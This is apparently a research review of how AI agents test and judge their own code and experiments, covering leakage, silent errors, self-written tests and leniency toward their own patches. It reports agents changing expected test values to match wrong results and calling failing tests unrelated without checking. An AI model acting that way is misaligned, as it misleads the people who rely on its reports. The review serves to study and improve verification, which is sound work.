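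An October 2026 study of 220 data-science tasks found the same problem on a larger scale. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), which consists of two AI-written summaries of the study, reports that most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more elaborate scaffolds did not eliminate these failures. Solutions with leakage also tended to report higher accuracy.

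Complexity may explain part of that correlation. Complicated solutions may leak more often because they have more steps, and they may also predict better even without a leak. But Sharma changed only the leak and scores still rose, so leaks probably cause at least part of the correlation. Whatever the cause, someone who picks the solution with the highest reported accuracy is more likely to pick one that leaks.

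*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) looked for several predefined kinds of leakage in The AI Scientist-v2 and found none in any run. But it found that another system, Agent Laboratory, had evaluated one method on only part of the benchmark and another on made-up data, and had disclosed neither in its paper. *SemPipes* (2026) found leakage in code generated by AIDE, an agent that had done well on a leading machine-learning benchmark, but could not tell whether leakage had affected published benchmark scores, because most benchmarks do not release the agents' final code.

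### How much an error message helps

The first experiments on self-debugging, in 2023, gave models the output of their failed programs and asked them to try again. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) summarizes two of them. Chen and colleagues found that models wrote better code when they could see test results or runtime information, though the gain depended on the quality of that feedback. Olausson and colleagues found that the gains were often modest after accounting for the computation used for repairs, and that models' weak feedback on their own code limited the gains. They also pointed out that models given feedback also get another attempt, and either could explain the improvement.

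Necula counted crashes and silent errors separately. Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning off, wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. A question might ask for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The model wrote three programs per question under each of four conditions, and an answer counted as right only if the data, figures, format and unit were all correct. The table gives the number of programs out of 90 for each condition.

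| What the model received | Ran | Ran, but wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 71 | 46 | 25 |
| The question and a description of the dataset | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| The same, plus up to two repairs with error messages | 90 | 21 | 69 |
| The same, plus up to two fresh attempts without error messages | 87 | 18 | 69 |

A second try fixed a failed program about as often when the model did not know the first had failed as when it saw the error message. But many of the failures were easy to avoid by chance. Of the 21 programs in the second condition that did not run, a safety filter had rejected 15 for importing a forbidden module. In a long experiment that crashes after hours of training, starting again without knowing the cause would waste far more time, and an error message would probably be more useful.

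Retries of either kind turned some programs that had failed to run into correct ones, but they reduced the number of silent errors, where a program ran and gave a wrong answer, only from 23 to 21 or 18. Giving the model a description of the dataset had a much larger effect, halving silent errors from 46 to 23. The model had selected the wrong slice of the data 39 times without the description, and rarely did so with it. Most of the silent errors that remained in the third condition were wrong formats or units, which are easier for a reader to spot than the wrong slice of data.

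Repeating the work and looking for disagreement may not expose a silent error either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had coding agents repair the same software problems five times each. When an agent failed silently, its five wrong repairs were nearly identical, because it had misread the problem the same way each time. GPT-5 and Llama 4 also failed silently on many of the same tasks, so checking with a second model would have missed many of these errors. On each of 16 tasks, however, only one of the four models tested was misled.

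### More runs finish, with wrong results

Crashes used to stop many experiments before they produced a result. In early 2025, the system in *CodeScientist* (2025) failed to implement 59% of the experiments it planned. More recent agents usually get their code to run. *RECLAIM* (2026) had four models try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and a language model sorted the runs by their main type of failure. The table groups some of those categories and covers 100 runs per model.

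| Model | Reproduced the claim | Build failed or no number produced | Result out of range, or wrong thing measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 3 | 41 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 22 | 8 | 52 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10 | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13 | 27 | 31 |

Of the 400 runs, 55 failed visibly and 160 are in the last column. The two models with the fewest visible failures reproduced the most claims but also produced the most wrong results, since code has to run before it can produce a result at all. The last column somewhat overstates the agents' errors, because 76 of its 160 runs are there only because their results fell outside the accepted range, and some papers may not reproduce even with correct code. The table leaves out another 63 runs that rebuilt the method but never checked the result.

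Two studies in other sciences had similar results. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found that agents reusing neuroscience datasets rarely failed because of simple execution errors. More often, they had misunderstood what the data meant or chosen an unsuitable way to process it. In *PRBench* (2026), agents trying to reproduce physics papers almost never worked backwards to find the cause when a program ran without crashing but produced the wrong output.

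### Turning silent errors into crashes

Programmers can make some silent errors visible with an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. One line would have stopped the leaf experiment, provided the agent had recorded which original photograph each copy came from:

```python
assert set(train_originals).isdisjoint(test_originals)
```

This works because the condition must hold whatever the classifier's accuracy is. Similar conditions can catch many other mistakes, such as a merge that doubles the number of rows or a probability greater than 1. A unit test checks one piece of the code by running it on an input for which the programmer knows the right output. With enough of both, more errors would trigger the retry loop, and an agent could repair many that it now reports as results.

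A language model does not have to think of every check itself. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) presents a library that blocks certain operations that cause data leakage. It also cites a 2022 tool that analyses code to detect three types of leakage, with 92.9% accuracy. People need such tools too. According to the same paper, Kapoor and Narayanan's count of publications with leakage has risen to 648, across 30 fields.

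Tools of this kind can detect a selection step that comes before the split. They are worse at detecting a variable that should not be in the data, like those in *LeakBench*. The code that uses it looks the same as the code for any other variable, and only someone who knows when the hospital recorded it can tell that it leaks. The catalogue entry *data leakage* also distinguishes leaks that a code check can reveal from leaks that require looking at the data.

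An agent can sometimes work out what score to expect without knowing the answer to its question. If two classes are equally common, shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole experiment should bring accuracy down to about 50%. The script that selected columns too early would still score far above that. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski et al.) proposes two similar checks, which alter the data to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise. Shuffling can miss a leak if it is done at the wrong step. In the leaf experiment, shuffling after the copying step would give copies of one photograph different labels, so memorising them would no longer help, and the score could fall to 50% with the leak still in place.

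Many errors can be caught only if someone supplies the expected value from outside. If a Eurostat program uses the whole population where it should use the labour force, every row count and range can still be correct. An agent that believes the whole population is the right choice will also use it in its tests. *FeatureArc* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that a test can check the right behaviour and still contain a wrong expected result. *Neurodata Without Boredom* suggests that scientists who share a dataset should also publish its expected statistics and working analysis code, so that agents have something to compare their output with.

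That helps with the input data, but nobody can publish the expected result of a new experiment. The agent with the leaf classifier could add a line that stops the program if accuracy exceeds 90%. This check would catch the contaminated score of 95%, but it would also stop a classifier that really was that accurate, and it would miss a smaller leak that raised accuracy from 75% to 85%.

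## Tests that agents write for their own solutions

An agent that tests its own solution usually has to supply the expected result itself. Luo and colleagues measured how often such tests give the correct verdict. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands in a terminal. One task is to complete an unfinished proof that n + m = m + n so that the proof checker Coq accepts it.

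### Grading the first solution

GLM-5.2 wrote a complete version of the proof and then ran Coq, which rejected one line. GLM-5.2 rewrote the line, and the new version compiled. The official score records only the final success, so Luo and colleagues also had to grade the version from before the check to learn what the check contributed.

Three language models read the record of each run without seeing its official score. They marked the command that first completed a solution the agent could have submitted, even if it was wrong. Then they classified the agent's first round of checks, up to its first repair, as exposing an error, exposing none or giving no usable result. Replaying the runs up to the marked command gave a valid grade in 98% of cases. The table shows the results in percent.

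| Measure | Average of ten models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 31.9 | 12.0 | 49.2 |
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.5 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error (detection rate) | 61.4 | 48.9 | 71.5 |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7 | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3 | 86.8 | 93.1 |
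| Passes that were right (pass reliability) | 51.5 | 29.8 | 67.3 |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired (repair rate) | 49.4 | 23.7 | 75.7 |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.3 | 26.6 | 78.7 |

Agents almost always checked their work, and the errors their checks reported were usually real. But nearly four in ten wrong solutions went undetected, and about half of the solutions that passed were wrong. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first solution and the last, and individual models gained between 14.6 and 36.5 points.

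The scaffold, Terminus-2, does not tell models to test their work, so the models started these checks themselves. Some checks were minimal, such as listing a folder to see whether a file existed, which counted as a pass if the file was there. The annotators also counted an error as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it, so on average agents noticed at most 61.4% of wrong solutions in the first round.

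If we multiply each model's share of wrong first solutions by its detection and repair rates, the first round accounts for about 18.5 of the 25.4 points gained. The agents must have gained most of the rest in later rounds by fixing errors they had missed in the first.

Models that repaired more of their detected errors also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. This is unsurprising, since the skills needed to solve a task also help to fix a failed attempt. But the four models with the highest final accuracy (GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) had the four lowest detection rates. As in Li's mathematics experiment, stronger models may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to detect.

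All these rates depend on the judgement of three annotating models, which scored between 77% and 87% on 20 runs whose labels people had corrected. The models agreed exactly on where the first solution was complete in only 74% of runs. Luo and colleagues also used a single scaffold for the whole diagnosis, and agents might check their work differently in another. The team went on to train weaker models to check their own work better.

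### What a pass is worth

The earlier formula for pass reliability is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in odds, the share of solutions that are right divided by the share that are wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)

In the averages above, 90.3% of correct solutions passed, and so did about 38.6% of wrong ones. A pass multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by 90.3/38.6, or 2.34. A pass reliability of 51.5% corresponds to odds of 1.06. Dividing by 2.34 gives odds of 0.45 before the check, which means that about 31% of first solutions were correct. The measured figure, 31.9%, differs slightly because the rates are averages over ten quite different models.

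A pass from the same checker would be much more reliable on easier tasks. If 80% of first solutions were correct, a pass would raise the odds that a solution is correct from 4 to 9.4, so about 90% of passing solutions would be correct. To reach 90% on the original tasks, the checker would have to catch about 95% of wrong solutions instead of 61%.

A pass can therefore be reliable even when the test is poor at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. A pass multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, but by only 1.8 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's passing solutions were still correct more often (64% of the time, compared with 30% for Qwen) because more of its first solutions were correct (49%, compared with 12%).

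### The last test before the agent stops

Someone who receives finished work usually sees the agent's last test rather than its first. *FeatureArc* reports results for ten newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that built software features in two to ten stages without being told whether their earlier stages worked. Overall, 50.4% of stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Among stages where the agent's own last test had passed, 52.7% did, so a pass multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.1.

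The tasks differ from those in TerminalBench, but timing probably explains part of the gap. By the last test, an agent has fixed many of the errors that its tests can detect, so further testing would miss most of those that remain.

Broader tests helped somewhat. When an agent's tests covered every stated requirement, 54.9% of stages were correct, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. But agents rarely retested earlier stages, and in 94.9% of cases where a stage failed, they never noticed the error. If they then ended the next stage on a passing test, that stage was correct only 24.5% of the time.

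The last test failed in 367 stages. In 321 of them, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started from, but it did so in only 23. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing test were correct.

Passing a project's own tests is somewhat better evidence that a repair is correct than passing tests the agent wrote. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines the first passing test in 893 software repairs by Qwen3.6-27B. The repairs were correct 72% of the time when the agent had run the test file that the hidden tests belong to, compared with 60% when it had run only a script it wrote itself.

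### Why an author's tests miss the author's errors

An agent that misreads a task will probably base both its solution and its tests on that misreading. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents by hand. They found that failures typically began within the first few steps and came mostly from errors in what the agent knew or believed. In such a run, the agent's misunderstanding precedes its first test.

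The most detailed evidence on scientific code comes from Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. They used 17 tasks from finite element analysis, which computes how structures bend and deform by dividing them into small pieces. Six models, each in two scaffolds, submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. The table shows the weaknesses in the agents' checks in those cases. The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can have several weaknesses.

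| Weakness of the check | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| It tested only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix and similar properties as proof that the numbers were right |
| It shared an error with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the program and the expected results |
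| The agent changed the test to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong result |
| The agent changed the program after the last test | 6.0% | An untested edit by GPT-5.6 Luna produced a negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative |
| It accepted almost any answer | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected value, so an answer of zero would have passed |

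Three language models assigned these labels, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed. The sample contains only wrong programs, so the shares explain failures but do not measure how often an agent's tests miss an error.

The two most common weaknesses involve cases that the agent did not think to test, which can happen even when its solution is correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent wrote a correct web service that tied certain keys to the user, but its tests never covered that behaviour. The researchers then planted a fault that tied the keys to the session instead. The faulty version passed all of the agent's tests, but an independent verifier caught the fault.

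*VerifierBench* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs to grade other solutions and included restrictions that the task did not justify. For eight of the 16 programs whose testing was examined, the agent had tried only solutions that the unjustified restriction allowed. Adding more tests of this kind would not expose the error, because the restriction never affects their results.

A test can also reuse the code it is supposed to check. In the leaf experiment, a test that compared file names would rely on names that the faulty copying code had assigned.

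### Measuring the shared mistake

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that when an agent running GPT-5-mini wrote both a fix for a software bug and a test meant to reproduce the bug, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 10.6% of cases. Part of the excess may arise because hard bugs make both the fix and the test more likely to be wrong, even when different people write the two.

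Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests under two conditions, using the same faulty programs in both. The models wrote tests either from the task description alone or after the faulty program in the same conversation. A test counted as catching the fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct one passed. Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty program.

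The tests written from the description caught more faults than the other tests. Coverage does not explain the difference, because both kinds of test ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average. The tests from the description also often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, which suggests that the other tests often ran the faulty case but checked for the wrong answer.

A model that sees buggy code can come to expect the wrong answer. The Java function StringUtils.equals should compare the characters in two pieces of text, even if Java stores them as different types. A real bug made it return "false" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found that after seeing this code, a model wrote a test that required "false".

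They repeated the exercise with 318 Java methods and 11 models. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests required the buggy behaviour and 2.98% caught the bug. When they saw the repaired code, 0.46% required the buggy behaviour and 8.51% caught the bug. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also tended to write the most tests requiring the buggy behaviour from buggy code. Their skill at reading code may have helped them work out what the faulty code did, which they then mistook for what it should do.

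### Asking for more tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether prompting agents to write more or fewer tests changed how many of 500 real software issues they solved. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 359. When the prompt asked for new tests, it created them for nearly all the issues and again solved 359. Two other models, which normally wrote many tests, solved 13 and 9 fewer issues when told not to write any. Neither drop was statistically significant, though a real loss of several percentage points remains possible.

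These agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out their code in other ways, so the result does not mean that checking is useless. It may also reflect what the new test files contained. For all five models that wrote enough files to compare, the files had more lines that printed a value than assertions, and a printed value helps only if the agent recognises that it is wrong. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 print lines and five assertions per issue.

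Writing good tests is also a separate skill from writing good code. Hamdi and colleagues had models give a single answer without running code. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time, but 74.3% of its tests met both conditions.

### Tests written without seeing the code

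The results on shared mistakes suggest hiding the code from the test writer. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had a model describe what a buggy method was meant to do, then write tests from that description alone. The share of tests that caught the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, even though the description came from buggy code. When the model saw both the description and the code, the share was only 3.17%.

Tests written this way can also reject correct programs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA) (2026)* reports on test suites that four models wrote from a specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted the correct human-written program. The suites rejected 13% to 84% of wrong programs, but this was measured on only 7 to 20 software projects per model. A specification leaves some choices open, and a test may reject a program that makes different choices than the test's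 author did.

Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 test them without seeing the source code, send back criticism and decide when to submit. This pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of getting a task right three times in a row, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent. But the single agents used other models, and neither Astra nor Fable worked alone with the ability to run and revise its code, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from separating writing from testing.

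*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* evaluates tests by checking whether they reject plausible but wrong fixes. One lax test required only that the output differ from the original wrong output, so a wrong fix could pass it. Among tests that correctly reproduced a bug, giving an agent the stricter half as guidance raised its success rate by 8.5 points, while giving it the laxer half did not raise it.

Researchers could measure all this because each task had a definite right answer, which many experiments lack. For example, a tester who saw only the request for a leaf classifier could check that no photograph appears in both the training and test sets, but would not know what accuracy to expect.

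## Judging one's own work and the same work from someone else

Hiding the code from the test writer helps keep the author's misreading out of the tests. But an agent checking its own experiment can usually see both the code and the conversation where it wrote it, and may then judge the code differently than if someone else had written it.

An authorship effect occurs when a model judges identical content differently because it appears as the model's own. Suppose an agent rereads its leaf script and doesn't notice that rotated copies cause leakage. It may not know about this kind of leakage, or it may like the script's tidy layout and long comments. In either case, it would judge the same script from a stranger the same way. But if it would have pointed out the fault in a stranger's copy, there is an authorship effect.

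To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers show a model the same text twice and change only the apparent author. If the model catches an error in one case but misses it in the other, lack of knowledge cannot explain the miss, and neither can style, because the words are the same.

With chat models, it is easy to present the same work as the model's own or as someone else's. Software turns the conversation into one text, with a marker before each message that gives its role: user, model, tool, or system (for standing instructions). An experimenter can put a sentence the model never wrote after the model's marker.

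### An error in the question or in the answer

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In the simplest example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3". The model explains that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when the error starts its own answer.

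The test had 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 grade-school problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the relative loss in accuracy when the error moves into the model's turn:

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right final answer | error in the user's message)

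Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer on 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error was in the user's message, but on 42.7% when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot on these questions, the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 42.7/99.7, or 57%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

This ratio leaves out the errors that a model misses both in the user's message and in its own turn. On the harder problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 79%. But 62% of its final answers were wrong even when the error was in the user's message, compared with 92% when it was in the model's own turn. Most of its failures on those problems therefore did not depend on who appeared to have made the error.

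Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12% of cases, and adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, close to the 84% it reached with reasoning on. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

The success of "Wait" also shows a limit of the design. Nobody asked the model to check anything, and an answer such as "The answer is 3" is already complete, so the model could stop there, whereas a model that receives a user's message has to reply to it. The experiment therefore measures whether a model reopens its own answer without being asked. We would expect an agent to do this more often when its scaffold prompts it to review its work. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate a message's role from its position in the conversation, and so limits the claim to conversational role rather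 than authorship.

The planted errors were also not the model's own. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author left most of these mistakes uncaught. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

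### Rating one's own patches

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on work they had done themselves. In the code-correctness experiment, a model received a real software issue with the relevant files and wrote a patch, a proposed change to the code. The project's tests determined whether the patch worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness in three formats:

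- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message
- in the next turn of a conversation, with the patch in the model's own previous message
- in the same answer in which it wrote the patch.

The results use AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the leakage experiments. Here it is the chance that a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one. It was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same answer, which means the ratings put about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, respectively.

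The decline came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of passing ones. For a research agent, this is worse than the reverse, because the work that most needs repair gets the largest increase in ratings. In a related experiment on patches that followed a planted malicious instruction, one of the formats implying that the model had written the patch made approval five times as likely.

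Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches. When they placed another model's patch in the rater's own turn, the leniency often disappeared. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 and then deploy a checker that scores 0.89 on its own work.

The AUROC figures come from one example, not an average over the ten models. The paper is also unclear about which model they belong to. In the text, the rater is Claude Sonnet 4, but in the caption of the matching figure, GPT-5 rates its own code. An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging patches by reading them, given how many wrong solutions agents approve in other studies. The failing patches in this sample may have been easy to recognise, in which case the size of the drop may differ for subtler faults.

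### Moving a wrong claim out of the model's thoughts

Many agents write their reasoning in blocks marked "thought" before they act or answer. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in such a block, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They kept only the tasks in which the model continued for two turns without correcting the claim. Then they asked the model to check its reasoning for any intermediate results that looked wrong.

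In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. In the other conditions, the researchers added an exact copy of it as a user's message, as the output of a tool, or in a block labelled "memory" in a system message. A language model judged whether the answer explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that did, with 30 tasks per row.

| Model and task | Thoughts only | User | Tool | Memory |
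|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Gemma-3-12B, mathematics | 30 | 97 | – | 97 |
| Phi-4-14B, mathematics | 20 | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 67 | 73 | 67 | 90 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), mathematics | 53 | 50 | 53 | 83 |
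| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), mathematics | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 80 | 57 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67 | 73 | 83 | 80 |

(Gemma-3 has no tool role.)

In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one new role raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The memory block did best in most of the mathematics settings, while a user's message did best on the ordering puzzles.

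A copy of the claim might help simply because it draws attention to the faulty step. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B by putting the copy in the same position but inside the model's own thoughts. The rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory block. With warnings in the prompt instead, the rate fell to 3% for a warning that previous thoughts might contain errors and to zero for one specifically about the arithmetic.

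The role accounts for only part of the effect. Plain square brackets around the copy brought the rate to 33%. A system message labeled with a nonsense word instead of "memory" reached only 30%, so the word itself mattered a lot.

The models often gave the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step. With the claim only in its thoughts, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77% of cases, and the memory block raised this only to 80%. With the memory block, Llama-3.3-70B named the error in 87% of cases, up from none, but its share of right final answers fell from 70% to 57%. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant.

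When a model solves a mathematics problem, correcting an error without mentioning it is nearly as good as correcting it openly. In an experiment, a silent correction can leave the wrong number in a log or table, where the model may use it again or copy it into the report. If the model reports the error, the user can at least search for the wrong number.

The main experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues changed the source of wrong claims only, so they measure something like how often models detect errors, but not how often models would also reject correct claims from a user or a tool. Such false alarms could be a serious problem, since models give up many right answers when a user challenges them. The AUROC in the patch experiment accounts for false alarms because it includes passing patches as well as failing ones.

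### Can a model recognise its own code?

A simple explanation of the authorship effect is that models recognise their own work and favour it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided the first strong evidence for this. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and models trained to recognise their own text better also came to prefer it more.

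A model that prefers its own output is not necessarily biased. A strong model comparing its answers with a weak model's should choose its own most of the time, because they are usually better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate these justified choices from favouritism.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether models recognize their own code. They showed five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one solution at a time and asked each model whether it had written the solution. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of its own solutions that a model correctly says it wrote and the share of other models' solutions that it correctly says it didn't write. Guessing and always answering "no" both give 50%. Across three sets of programming tasks, the models scored between 49%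 and 58%.

The models seemed to do better when they had to pick their own solution from a pair. GPT-5 chose correctly 82% of the time when its solution was paired with Grok 4 Fast's. But GPT-5 writes much longer solutions, and always picking the longer one would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions were the shortest, chose correctly only about 30% of the time, well below chance. Most of the models seemed to pick the longer, better-documented solution as their own.

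Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type annotations and renamed the variables, which did not change how many solutions passed their tests. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to about chance. The one clear case of self-preference they had found, in which Claude Haiku favoured its own solutions without knowing who wrote them, also disappeared. A classifier trained for the purpose could still tell most pairs apart, so the code contained signs of its author that the language models did not use.

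Results outside code are less reassuring. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that model judges favour their own outputs and those of related models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports strong self-preference in word-association tests and in evaluations of job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots. Those tasks leave more room for taste than checking whether a patch passes its tests.

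### Three explanations

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models normally write polished ones, rather than a mistake followed by its correction. In five ordinary training sets, the median example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though nearly all the examples were not about mathematics.

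The scarcity of examples explains why "Wait" works and why reasoning models do so well on Tsui's test. It explains the patch ratings less well, because a model asked for a rating doesn't need to interrupt itself. When Khullar and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk of its own code, it did not consistently become less lenient.

Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognise their own answers, because the leniency was strongest when a model rated a patch it had actually written. But the models in *Style, Not Self* could barely recognise their own code. Recognition is also a poor explanation for the other two experiments, where the model hadn't written the planted errors but moving them still had a large effect.

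Models' leniency toward their own work doesn't seem to come from believing that the work is theirs, because telling them they wrote it does not produce the same leniency. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation and varied only the stated author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. They shifted far more when the patch came from the model's own earlier turn.

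Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on message roles. Training gives a model much practice in responding to users and tools, but little in treating its own thoughts as claims it can reject. They call the missing property addressability. Its absence would explain why their models recalculated correctly without naming the error. It does not explain the patch ratings, because the user had already asked about a specific patch. The weak result with the nonsense label also shows that a role marker is not enough by itself.

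Tsui found some evidence inside two small models that roles matter. Subtracting the typical difference in internal activity between the model's turn and the user's message made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activity along the direction of that difference, so it must work in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a more mathematical explanation, based on how an error's influence spreads through the model's attention from one step to the next.

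The experiments probably measure different abilities. Tsui tested whether a model revisits an answer without being asked, Chen and colleagues tested whether it identifies a wrong step during an audit, and Khullar and colleagues tested how it rates a finished piece of work. A single cause may not explain all their results.

### Evidence from newer models

These three experiments used only models from 2025 or earlier. More recent tests mostly change who the model is told wrote the work, which had little effect on the older models too.

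Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that document, the label changed the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a similar test in which two coding agents graded 25 pieces of Python code, randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex, a human programmer or no named author. Neither agent meaningfully favoured its own company's label.

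These results suggest that newer models show little bias toward work labeled as their own, but they do not show how a late-2026 model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would rate a patch it had written earlier in the same conversation. Newer models usually reason before they answer, so the blind spot Tsui found has probably shrunk. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, named the planted error in all 57 of Chen and colleagues' trials, even when the claim appeared only in its thoughts. But Qwen3-30B also reasons and still gained 30 points from the memory block, and Claude Sonnet 4 still rated leniently when it reasoned for longer. Someone would have to repeat the patch experiment on current models to find out how they rate their own patches.

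### Reviewing code in a fresh context

The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation and present the work as a user's message. The model then doesn't see the code as its own earlier turn or the reasoning that led to it. *Self-Attribution Bias*, a forum post about Khullar and colleagues' paper, recommends this. The accompanying discussion reports that models in a new conversation rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches.

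Reviewing work in a fresh conversation does not always find more errors than reviewing it in the original one. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued for separating writing from review, partly because separate review had a significant advantage in its first run. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reanalysed the data, which cover 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors and probably written by Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares the two kinds of review. F1 combines the other two measures into one score.

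| Measure (percent) | Same conversation | New conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 26.2 | 31.5 |
| F1 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

The difference in F1 was not significant, and the two kinds of review found mostly the same errors. A second review in the same conversation lowered F1 to 21.7%, significantly worse than a single review in a new conversation.

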